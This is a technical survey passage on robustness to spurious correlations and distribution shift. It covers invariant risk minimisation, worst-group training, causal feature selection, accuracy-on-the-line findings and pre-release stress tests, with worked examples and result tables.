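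Masks on a few training examples can be enough to change which features a network relies on. In one experiment, either of two rules could perfectly sort a set of tiny coloured images, and the network learned the same rule on every run. It learned the other rule when the researchers added masks over the pixels the first rule used. This took masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but only 50 when the researchers included masked images in every training step.

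The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is hard to set. Developers usually choose such numbers by accuracy on held-out data, but if the held-out pictures also contain the grey squares, a model that uses the squares scores best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the ordinary loss.

Another variant handles cases where nobody can supply a mask. A program trains one model, finds the inputs that model is most sensitive to in each example, masks them and trains a second model. It repeats this until accuracy drops or the influential inputs stop changing. On the tiny coloured images, the first two models learned the two rules and the third did no better than guessing. On the digits with grey squares, the second model already reached normal test accuracy, although nobody had told the program about the squares. Some later models used the squares again, so an expert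 still has to look at the models and pick one.

A mask can also only cover a feature that occupies a specific part of the input. Someone can draw a box around the printed letters on an X-ray, but not around the sharpness of the whole image or the patient's sex. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that masks are hard to specify when individual inputs, such as pixels, mean little by themselves.

Drawing masks by hand for thousands of images is slow, so Yang (2026), in *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification*, used a model trained on pictures and text to produce them. The model takes the names of the classes and of common backgrounds and marks the region of each picture that shows the object. The classifier first trains in the ordinary way, and then a second phase penalises it for relying on other regions. Yang reports better results than ordinary training on the digits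 with grey squares, on bird photographs and on pictures of meat dishes. The developer no longer needs to draw masks but has to rely on the other model to locate the object correctly.

### Invariant risk minimisation

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed a method that needs training data from several environments, with each example labeled by environment, but doesn't need anyone to name the unwanted feature. They point out that developers usually shuffle their data before splitting it, which destroys the evidence of which correlations vary between sources.

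The method looks for a way of turning inputs into features, Φ, on which one classifier, w, is the best possible in every environment at once:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best classifier on Φ in each environment e,

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. In the earlier example of cows and camels, the background matched the label 99% of the time in one country and 91% in another. The best weight for the background is therefore ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 in the first country and 2.3 in the second, so no single classifier that uses it is best in both. The outline is right 80% of the time in each country, and its best weight is 1.39 in both.

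Searching for Φ and w together is difficult, because every candidate Φ requires finding the best classifier in each environment. The practical version replaces the condition with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ·(dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)²].

Here f is the whole model, and w is a number that multiplies its scores. If scaling all the scores slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the derivative of that environment's loss with respect to w is not zero, and the penalty is positive.

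Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that they coloured red or green. They labelled digits up to 4 as 0 and the rest as 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so a digit's shape predicted its label 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
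|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The method lost almost 17 points in the training environments but gained 50 in the test environment. It came within about six points of a model that had no access to colour information.

### Objections to invariant risk minimisation

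The penalty is much weaker than the original condition. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces Coloured MNIST to two inputs, x₁ for the digit and x₂ for the colour, each +1 or −1 like the label y. In one example, the digit matches the label 90% of the time in every environment, while the colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. The paper compares the losses (half the mean squared error) of the best model under each objective.

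| Objective | Loss in training environments | Loss in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original condition | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Rescaling check only | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The model that only had to pass the rescaling check did worse in the test environment than the model from ordinary training. With this loss, a model f passes the check if the average of f·y equals the average of f². Let f = a·x₁ + b·x₂, and let m be the average of x₂·y, which is 0.6 and 0.5 in the two training environments and −0.8 in the test environment. The average of f·y is 0.8a + bm, and the average of f² is a² + b² + 1.6abm. With a = 0.625 and b = 0.33, the two are equal whatever m is, so the model passes in every environment of this kind while still using colour. It also has a lower training loss than a model that uses only the digit, so training favours it.

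In this example, the damage is to the model's confidence, not its answers. All three models in the table follow the digit whenever it conflicts with the colour, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment.

The method can also fail when there are too few training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that, when every relation is linear, the method finds the ideal predictor if there are more training environments than unstable features, and otherwise relies on unstable features. Data from four hospitals would therefore protect against at most three unstable features, and chest X-rays probably have more. The paper also proves that some non-linear predictors do almost perfectly on the penalised objective but behave like ordinary ones once the data differ enough from the training environments. If the unstable correlations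 reverse, these predictors have an accuracy close to zero. The proof shows that such predictors exist, not that training will find them. On Coloured MNIST, where the correlation did reverse, training found a much better predictor.

That success has been hard to extend. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes a version of Coloured MNIST with two colours for each label. It reports that the original code, tried with two ways of dividing the data into environments, never did better than ordinary training, although a model trained on grey digits worked perfectly. In *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues found that performance can drop dramatically in the situation where developers most need help, when the unstable feature is strongly correlated with the label.

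Arjovsky and colleagues argue that a predictor stays valid under every allowed change to its surroundings only if it uses the direct causes of the outcome. But in many tasks the outcome causes the inputs, as measles causes its rash. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, point out that a model restricted to causes would then have no inputs to use.

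Jiang and Veitch instead divide what the model learns into a stable part, which it uses everywhere, and an unstable part, whose weights developers can re-estimate from a few labelled examples in each new environment. This keeps information that invariant risk minimisation would discard. In the cow example, the model could still use the background in a country with plenty of grass. Even when causal features are available, restricting a model to them may not help, since a comparison covered in the next section found that models with all the features did better.

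### Worst-group training and last-layer retraining

Group labels are more specific than environment labels because they combine the correct answer with the value of the unwanted feature. The standard test is Waterbirds, the image collection in which landbirds mostly appear against land and waterbirds against water. Of its four groups, the rare ones are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

Worst-group training (the literature calls it Group DRO) minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

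minimise over θ the maximum over groups g of the average loss in g.

A model that relies on the background misclassifies almost every waterbird on land, so it scores poorly on this objective however common the other groups are. In the cow example, following the outline is right 80% of the time in each group, and no other rule has higher accuracy on its worst group.

The version in general use, by Sagawa and colleagues, keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high, which makes training steadier. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that this weighting is not enough on its own, because a large network can memorise the few waterbirds on land and still rely on the background. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added strong penalties on large weights, stopped training early and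 raised each group's loss by C/√n, where n is the size of the group and C is a number the developer sets. This adds 0.35C for a group of 8 pictures and 0.05C for a group of 392.

Kirichenko and colleagues introduced last-layer retraining, which assumes that an ordinary network has already learned to recognise the birds but gives the background too much weight in its last layer. Developers freeze the other layers and retrain the last one on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. Retraining takes minutes rather than hours.

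According to Delzer and Bender, Sagawa and colleagues reported that worst-group training gave significantly higher accuracy than ordinary training on the worst-performing group in both Waterbirds and a collection of celebrity portraits. Kirichenko and colleagues reached similar results by retraining the last layer on a balanced set a quarter of the size of the training data. Worst-group training requires a group label for every training and validation example, while last-layer retraining requires group labels only for the balanced set, which should preferably contain examples the network has not seen. The size of the smallest group limits the balanced set. For example, a collection with 8 waterbirds on land allows 8 pictures from each of the four groups, or 32 in total.

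Both methods need labels for the unreliable feature. Knowing only which environment each example came from gives weaker protection. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that minimising the worst error across environments amounts to ordinary training with different weights on the environments. In both training environments of Coloured MNIST, colour predicts the label better than the digit's shape does, so no such weighting would make a model ignore colour.

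### Ordinary training as a competitor

In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who had both helped to write the paper on invariant risk minimisation, released DomainBed, a testbed that compared specialised methods with ordinary training under the same conditions. Kamath and colleagues summarise the result as showing that, with modern networks and standard ways of varying the training pictures, ordinary training did as well as the best specialised methods. Jiang and Veitch add that a method that does well on one benchmark commonly does worse than ordinary training on another. Yao and colleagues' tests on later data, described earlier, had a similar outcome.

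Tuning explains part of this. Most of these methods have a setting such as λ that controls how strongly they discourage unstable features, and the developer has to choose it without seeing data from the new environment. A developer who tuned invariant risk minimisation on Coloured MNIST using held-out pictures from the two training environments would choose λ = 0, which is the same as ordinary training, because it scores 87.4% on those pictures and the invariant model scores 70.8%. In the test environment, ordinary training scores 17.1%. Choosing a better value requires data in which the correlation between colour and label is weaker or reversed, or a reason to distrust colour. A developer with either could also remove the colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

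### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender tested five correction methods where data are scarce, as they often are in medicine. The five image collections were artificial squares, celebrity portraits sorted by smile, the same portraits sorted by hair colour, tissue slides from two hospitals, and ovarian follicles. Four of the collections had two versions that differed in how the unwanted feature was distributed. Each of these eight versions had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and its rare groups had 8 images for training and 2 for validation. The researchers first trained a network normally and then applied each method to it.

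Two of the methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, look for the direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the unwanted feature. P-ClArC removes that direction, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on sensitivity to it. This penalty extends the idea of Ross and colleagues to features that have no fixed place in the picture.

The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses an image generator to edit each picture just enough to change the classifier's answer. An expert then judges whether the right answer has changed too. If darkening the watermark makes the classifier predict a smile, the expert confirms that the person is still not smiling, and the edited picture goes into the training data with its original label. This adds examples to the rare groups.

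The table averages the study's results over all nine datasets. The first column of figures weights every group equally. The researchers gave correct group labels to the methods that need them.

| Method | Accuracy averaged over groups | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Worst-group training | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Removing the feature's direction | 75.2% | 47.9% |
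| Penalising the feature's direction | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Adding edited pictures | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Every method helped on average, and adding edited pictures helped most, but the comparison favours that method in some ways. Bender helped to invent it. The "expert" was a second network trained on balanced data. A hospital with 8 images of a rare group would not have such data, although a human expert might do as well as the network. Last-layer retraining had to reuse images that the network had often already memorised, so there was little error left to learn from. Worst-group training normally starts from scratch, but here it started from a network that already relied on the wrong feature.

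The ranking of the methods also changed from one dataset to another. On one version of the tissue slides, adding edited pictures left average accuracy at 75.4% and lowered accuracy on the worst group, while last-layer retraining reached the best average, 81.8%. On the follicles, where the balanced set had 93 images per group instead of 8, last-layer retraining raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to the best score of 83.9%. Its weak average in the table is probably due more to the shortage of rare examples than to the method.

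Developers rarely have group labels, so Delzer and Bender also tried to produce them automatically. They used the clustering method that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used to group a classifier's decisions by the pixels behind them. It worked reliably only for the artificial squares, where the unwanted feature was the brightness of the background. For four of the nine datasets it gave no usable labels, and in another only 20% of the images it assigned to one rare group belonged there. On some tissue slides it picked out a black bar across the image instead of the difference in colour between slides from different hospitals.

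Choosing between versions of a corrected model was just as difficult. With two validation images in a rare group, measured accuracy there can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On the portraits sorted by hair colour, the setting with the best validation score did not have the best test score. On the follicles with automatic labels, Delzer and Bender found that picking the version with the best validation score was little better than picking at random.

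### ADAPT, a method built for drift

The methods so far treat hospitals, colours or backgrounds as the source of change. ADAPT is designed for models used as conditions change over time. Xiong and colleagues proposed it in the comparison of suicide-risk models described earlier. It assumes that future relations between features and outcome will resemble some mixture of those seen so far, and it can be used without anyone having to name unstable features. It works in three steps.

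1. Fit a separate logistic regression to each past year and one to the current year, keeping some current patients aside.
2. Form weighted mixtures of these models and keep only those that predict the outcomes of the patients set aside reasonably well. The remaining mixtures stand for plausible futures.
3. Find the model whose loss is lowest in the worst of these futures. An approximation around the current model gives the answer in a single calculation, without repeated training.

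The developer needs only the fitted weights from past years, not the patients' records, which helps when privacy rules prevent hospitals from keeping or sharing those records. A tuning parameter in the second step sets how far a plausible future may differ from the present.

Xiong and colleagues compared it with several alternatives on records from Mass General Brigham. The most cautious was maximin, which also guards against the worst case but treats every mixture of past years as a possible future, including mixtures that no longer fit current patients. The last two columns show the share of its lead over guessing that each model lost as it aged.

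| Method | AUC on patients from the training year | Lost after 2 years | Lost after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| One model on all years so far | 0.800 | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 3.5% | 5.2% |

Maximin's lead over random guessing started 27% smaller than ADAPT's and shrank by about 2.5 percentage points less over eight years. In these records, the slower decline never made up for the weaker start. On patients from 2020, maximin models from different training years had an average AUC of 0.808, while the worst ADAPT model, with training data up to a decade old, scored 0.862. Maximin did worse because, although its weights varied least from year to year, it had shrunk them all and so made little use even of strong predictors such as earlier self-harm.

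The pattern was similar when Xiong and colleagues applied the models to patients at Duke University's hospitals. ADAPT lost 2.6% of its lead after two years, and a model trained on a single year lost 11.5%. Maximin lost only 1.8% after eight years, but it again started with the lowest AUC, 0.749 compared with 0.846 for ADAPT.

ADAPT scored 0.815 when the models were new, against 0.800 for pooling all past years, and its advantage grew as the models aged. These results come from the method's own developers, who tested one outcome and used only logistic regressions. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about mixtures can fail when an event unlike anything in the past, such as a new pandemic, produces relations that no mixture of earlier years contains.

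## Whether accuracy on old data predicts accuracy on new data

Methods that discourage unstable features often lower in-distribution accuracy, as the most cautious method did in the suicide-risk comparison. That loss is worth accepting only if the models with the best held-out scores are not also the best on new data. In most comparisons they are, so a developer has a good argument for choosing the model with the best held-out score and ignoring which features it uses.

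### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from rules that copy the answer of the most similar training example to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out examples from the same source as its training data and on examples from a different source. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points fell close to a straight line for most pairs of sources, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line.

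The line appears on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. In the table, R² is 1 if a line fits every point exactly and 0 if it explains none of the variation in the points.

| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | A new collection built in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
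| ImageNet photographs | A new collection built in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Accuracy was usually lower on the new data, but by a predictable amount. On CIFAR-10, training a model for longer or on more examples from the same source changed its accuracy on the old and new data together, but didn't raise its accuracy on the new data above what its accuracy on the old data predicted. Most networks in the yearbook study, *Drift Happens*, also kept their accuracy ranking on later portraits.

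Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple mathematical model. Each example has many features, whose values scatter around one centre for the first class and the opposite centre for the second. In the new data, the distance between the centres shrinks by a factor α, the scatter grows by a factor γ, and the centres also move in a random direction. For any linear classifier trained without information about that direction, they prove that

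Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(old accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit scale. The approximation improves as the number of features grows. If α/γ is 0.7, models that score 80%, 90% and 95% on the old data score about 72%, 82% and 88% on the new data, so their order stays the same.

The proof assumes that the shift weakens every useful feature by the same proportion. The random movement does little harm because, among thousands of possible directions, it will almost certainly miss the ones a model relies on. But a change in where photographers work makes the background less useful for identifying the animal without affecting the animal's outline, so it does the most damage to the models that rely most on the background.

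Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Models that were 95% accurate on tissue slides from the old hospitals were anywhere from about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, to 95% accurate on slides from a new one.

### Causal features against all features

If the causes of an outcome have the same effect in every environment, a model that uses only those causes should keep its accuracy in new ones. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks with tabular data, such as predicting income, diabetes or death in hospital. Each task had a natural split between old and new environments.

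Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and a doctor's advice. They counted a feature as causal if it almost certainly influenced the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome influenced the feature. A broader set, "arguably causal", added features whose influence was plausible or ran both ways. When the outcome was diabetes, they classed education and past smoking as causal and obesity as arguably causal. They left high blood pressure out of both sets because diabetes raises the risk of it. They then trained about 42,000 models on the different sets.

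In all 16 tasks, models trained on all the features were the most accurate on both old and new data, within the margin of error. Their accuracy also fell no more than that of models trained on causal features. In the five tasks with features that the outcome influences, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy on new data. Invariant risk minimisation and four related methods never beat standard models trained on the broader set of causal features.

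*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reports average accuracies for eight of the same tasks. With gradient-boosted trees, the strict causal set scored 81.2% on old data and 69.9% on new data, while all the features scored 85.2% and 77.0%. On new data, the broader causal set scored 76.7% with the trees, almost as much as all the features, and 73.8% with a neural network, slightly more than the 73.3% for all the features.

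The strict causal feature sets were often very small. To predict hospital deaths, Nastl and Hardt chose 5 features out of 7,491. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the strict causal models did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone, so these results partly measure how much accuracy a model loses when it has very little information.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that many of the chosen features were not stable. They looked at three of the tasks with the largest gaps between the two kinds of model, using Nastl and Hardt's measurements of how each feature's relation to the outcome changed. That relation had changed most for many of the "causal" features, including race and place of birth in the income task, and had hardly changed for many of the other features. The experiment is therefore better evidence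 about features that experts believe to be causes than about stable features.

Nastl and Hardt would accept part of this. They note that smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but much less in California, and that hidden factors may distort the relations they studied. Their result still matters to developers because they have the same expert opinion to work with and would probably have lost accuracy by following it. The one clear exception does not support using causal features either. When predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, the researchers got better accuracy on new data after removing the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause, and they could not explain why.

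### When a hidden cause shifts

Reddy and colleagues suggest why features that don't cause the outcome can still help predict it. Many outcomes have an unrecorded cause that often influences the recorded features too. If this hidden cause differs between environments, even a feature that does cause the outcome can have a misleading relation to it.

Suppose a university predicts exam marks from weekly hours of study in three courses of equal size. In every course, an extra hour adds 2 marks. Harder courses make students study longer and also lower their marks, but nobody recorded difficulty. Students average 3 hours and 80 marks in the easy course, 6 hours and 65 marks in the middle one, and 9 hours and 50 marks in the hard one. Within each course, a third of the students study an hour less than the average and a third an hour more. A straight line fitted to all the students falls by 4.3 marks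 for each extra hour. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

If a keen class takes the easy course and studies for 6 hours on average, it will average 86 marks, but the line predicts 65. If harder courses have longer reading lists and the data include each list's length, the model can use that length to estimate difficulty and learn that study adds 2 marks an hour, even if the length itself has no effect on marks.

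In a simulation of this kind by Reddy and colleagues, a regression on the one recorded cause got the direction of its effect wrong, as did invariant risk minimisation and worst-group training. Adding summary figures for each environment, such as the average of the recorded cause, corrected the direction. Adding a feature that the hidden cause influenced further reduced the error on new environments. They also prove that such features reduce concept shift, which they measure as the information the environment adds about the outcome beyond the model's features.

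The real data are consistent with this account but do not prove it. In all eight datasets, the inputs, the outcomes and the relation between them differed across environments. A shift in a hidden cause would produce such differences, but so could a change in how each state defines an outcome. A stand-in feature also has to stay linked to the hidden cause. If the university shortened every reading list, for example, the model would treat every course as easy.

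### Preferring causal features without requiring them

A developer can favour likely causes and still let the model use everything else. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) does this with a program that builds new features from old ones, for example by multiplying two columns. The program first estimates from the data which features influence the outcome directly, indirectly or not at all. Three learning agents then choose which groups of features to combine and how. They earn a reward when the new feature improves accuracy on validation data, and a larger one when the feature draws on likely causes.

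The researchers tested the program on US census data, using gradient-boosted trees for the predictions. They compared it with the original features and with GRFG, a similar program without causal guidance. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and balance missed cases against false alarms, on the old data and then on the new.

| Task and shift | Original features | GRFG | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
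| Income, California to Ohio | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| Employment, California to Texas | 0.81 → 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.39 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.37 | 0.79 → 0.72 |

In the first two rows, the causal guidance lowered the score on old data by about 0.01 and raised it on new data by 0.05 to 0.10. GRFG's features did worse than the original ones on new data every time, so a search guided only by accuracy on old data can add unstable features.

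These results are compatible with Nastl and Hardt's. CAFE never removed a feature for not being a cause, and Malarkkan and colleagues did not compare it with a model restricted to causes. The evidence is also thin, because it covers three shifts from one data source and includes no measure of how much the scores vary between runs. In a separate simulation, the researchers hid some of the true causes from CAFE. Its advantage over GRFG was 4.3% with one cause hidden and 1.2% with three. The advantage disappeared when they made large changes to the effects of the causes.

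### Where better models do worse

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed reversals because of the models they compared. Returning to the tissue slides, they took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, accuracy on the old hospitals rose slightly with more passes while accuracy on the new hospital fell. The pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together and included only the models with ten passes.

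The classifiers differed little in accuracy on the old hospitals, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty that pushed each one to rely on different features. These covered a wider range of accuracy and made the reversal obvious. Few developers would train such models, but the reversal also appeared with ordinary methods on four of five other datasets, to varying degrees. On Waterbirds and on a collection of dated research papers, the version of a model with the best held-out score was often not the best on the new data, so a developer who stopped training when that score peaked would miss the better version.

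Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that accuracy on old data can correlate positively with accuracy on a new dataset as a whole but negatively with accuracy on a large part of it. They trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections to tell scans with a medical finding from scans without one, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Across models, the correlation between accuracy on the old and new data was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 new images, about three quarters of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on the old data tended to do worse on these images.

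A program called OODSelect chose the subset. It starts from a table that records which images each model got right, and gives every image a weight s between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

corr(old accuracy, accuracy on the weighted images) + λ·(S − Σs)²,

where S is the number of images the researchers want and λ sets how strictly the program keeps to that number. The images with high weights form the subset.

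A program that searches for a negative correlation might find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues calculated the final correlation on models not used in the search. The reversal was weaker but still present when the search and the test used different families of network. The correlation stayed strongly positive in random subsets. It was near zero in subsets of the images that models most often got wrong, so the selected images were not simply the hardest. The share of scans without a finding was almost the same in the selected subset (39%) as in the full collection (38%).

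These checks are good evidence that the reversal is not an accident of particular models. They are weaker evidence that it would hold for future patients, because the program chose images based on the models' right and wrong answers, the test then scored those same answers, and the researchers did not check the pattern on new images. The checks also do not establish the cause. Unstable features would produce a reversal, but so would a hospital labeling certain scans differently, because the models that had best learned the old labels would then make the most errors.

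The correlation also does not measure how large the differences in accuracy are. Suppose model A is better than model B on the old data. On the new hospital's subset, A scores 76% and B 77%, while on the remaining 23% of images A scores 93% and B 81%. Model A is worse on most images but still better overall, by about 80% to 78%. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the best average model could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data (Jarvis, 2026, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*). A correlation of −0.60 supports the milder claim that better models tend to do worse on the subset.

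The subset matters most if someone can describe the patients in it. This was partly possible for the X-rays, because conditions of the lining around the lungs were more common in the subset. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with these conditions, so a hospital with many such patients could choose the wrong model by looking at the overall score. The subsets where the trend reversed were smaller in the other datasets, ranging from 6% of the images in a collection of drawings and photographs to about half the comments in a test of toxic language. The researchers asked AI models to describe the subsets of ordinary photographs, but the descriptions were unreliable.

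### How far the relation has to move

Machlanski and colleagues used a simulation to find out when a causal model wins. In a version with one feature of each kind, the outcome is

y = x + s·r + noise,

where x is a cause with a fixed effect, r is an unstable feature, and s is the strength of its relation to the outcome. In the training data s is 1. They found that a regression on both features did better when s stayed at 1, and a regression on x alone did better when s became −1.

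If x, r and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1, the equation gives a mean squared error on new data of 1 + (1 − s)² for the model with both features and 1 + s² for the model with x alone.

| Strength of the unstable relation in new data (s) | Error using both features | Error using the stable feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 1 (as in training) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
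| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 5.00 | 2.00 |

The two models do equally well when the relation has lost half its strength. If it has lost less than that, the model that uses all the features is better, even though it is less accurate than it was before the relation weakened. If it has lost more, the model that uses only the stable feature is better, and the gap grows quickly if the relation reverses. The point where they are equal differs from task to task (for the cows and camels, it came when the background agreed with the label 80% of the time), but a small change in an unstable relation rarely makes it better to leave the feature out.

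*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024) gives theoretical evidence that a dataset is a fair test of causal methods if its unstable correlations reverse or weaken enough in the new data. It also gives theoretical evidence that datasets with a reversal do not show a strong accuracy-on-the-line pattern, in which models that are more accurate on old data are also more accurate on new data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, conclude that many popular benchmarks cannot test protection against unstable features because they contain no harmful shift in those features. That is a good reason not to treat accuracy on the line as proof of safety, but it is not evidence that harmful shifts are common. A developer whose data change only mildly would still do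 best with the model that uses every feature.

Specialised methods may not help much even when the shift is large. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes tests on medical data with artificial correlations that flipped in the new environment. The specialised methods significantly outperformed ordinary training only when the correlation was extreme and ordinary training did worse than chance. They still fell well short of a model trained on data without the artificial correlation.

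A developer with data from several years or hospitals can estimate how much a relation varies by fitting the same model to each one separately and comparing the weights. A feature whose weight stays within a fifth of its average is probably worth keeping. One whose weight falls below half its average in some hospitals, or changes sign, is a candidate for removal. The developer also needs to know why the relation holds. If doctors stopped marking suspicious moles with ink, the link between ink and melanoma would disappear in a day, however steady it had been.

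## Stress tests before release

A stress test checks one required behaviour that a held-out test does not. For example, comparing a model's answers on the same moles with and without surgical ink can reveal that it relies on the ink.

### Stating a behaviour and testing it

D'Amour and colleagues start from a "contract", an explicit statement of how the model should behave that a test can prove wrong. For example, a test could disprove "Changing the day on which someone applied for a loan changes the decision on at most 1% of applications", because it specifies the input, the change and the limit. "The model should ignore irrelevant details" is too vague to disprove. The held-out test checks only the contract that average error will stay low on more data like the training data. D'Amour and colleagues use three types of stress test: results by subgroup, results on shifted data, and paired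 inputs.

A subgroup test computes a model's score separately for each hospital, age band or other group, so it can reveal a weakness that the average hides. In one study, researchers trained ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs, then measured accuracy by skin type. Within some skin types, accuracy varied more from copy to copy than overall accuracy did, so the measured gaps between skin types depended on which copy was tested.

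Small groups make such results noisy. The test set had only 109 pictures of one skin type, so an accuracy of 70% on them would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. Only one skin type, which had 798 pictures, showed extra variation that was hard to explain by chance. Subgroup tests also miss groups that nobody has recorded, such as the X-ray subsets that an optimisation program found.

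A shifted-data test measures how much a model's average accuracy drops when the data differ from the training data in a chosen way, for example because pictures are pixelated or come from a camera missing from the training set. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their pixelation test on a much larger network, pretrained on 300 million pictures. It got 55.5% of the pixelated pictures right, compared with 19.7% for the smaller network, but its accuracy on them still varied about nine times as much between copies as its accuracy on the ordinary test.

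Average results can hide differences between models. Two copies of the eye-disease model had almost the same calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth. A test on shifted data may not show why a model failed, because a new camera or hospital usually changes many things at once.

A paired test changes one thing in an input and compares the two answers. The developer does not need to know the right answer, only whether the change should affect it. In one test, a language model rated how similar "a doctor is walking" was to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". The two ratings should be equal. Across 100 models with similar held-out scores, the correlation between the gap in ratings for an occupation and the actual share of women in it ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. Paired tests can show which features a model uses, but they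 don't check whether its answers are right, so a lending model that refused every applicant would pass every test in which the answer should stay the same.

### A paired test on 1,000 loan applications

In this invented example, a lender trains ten models that differ only in their random seed, and each classifies about 90% of held-out applications correctly. The lender then takes 1,000 weekday applications and changes only the day, to Sunday. The numbers of decisions that change, from the best model to the worst, are 4, 6, 9, 11, 14, 18, 23, 31, 47 and 87.

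The models change an average of 25 decisions in 1,000, or 2.5%, but the worst changes its decision more than 20 times as often as the best. This gap is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of applications, because a model with a true rate of 2.5% would usually score between 1.5% and 3.5% in a sample of 1,000. Only three of the ten models meet the 1% limit, so a lender that trained a single model would have had a 30% chance of getting one that passes. The held-out test did not show these differences, perhaps because few of its applications came in on a Sunday.

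The direction of the changes also matters. If 80 of the worst model's 87 changes are from approval to refusal and 7 are the reverse, the model scores Sunday applications as riskier, and approvals fall by 73 per 1,000. An even split would suggest that the change of day pushes borderline cases in both directions.

Counting changed decisions misses some of the effect. If changing the day raises a safe borrower's predicted risk from 2% to 4%, the lender still approves the loan, so it should compare the predicted risks too. The test also changes only one field. If people who apply at weekends tend to apply late at night, a model could learn the same pattern from the hour, and changing the day would not reveal it.

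### Testing on later data

A random split overstates how well a model will predict the future, because the model trains on records from the same period as the test records. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) studied a ship whose instruments recorded data every second. If a random 80% of such records go into training, 96% of the test records have a training record from one second before or after, so the model can score well by filling in the gaps between records it has seen. When the researchers trained on the earliest 80% and tested on the rest, the ranking of the two families of models being compared reversed.

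A rolling test repeats this kind of split at several dates and tests each model on the period just after its training data. The results fill the cells just to the right of the diagonal in a drift matrix. A lender's training data should include only what it would have known at the time. If it takes a year to learn whether a borrower repaid, the lender has to leave out the last year of loans before each test period.

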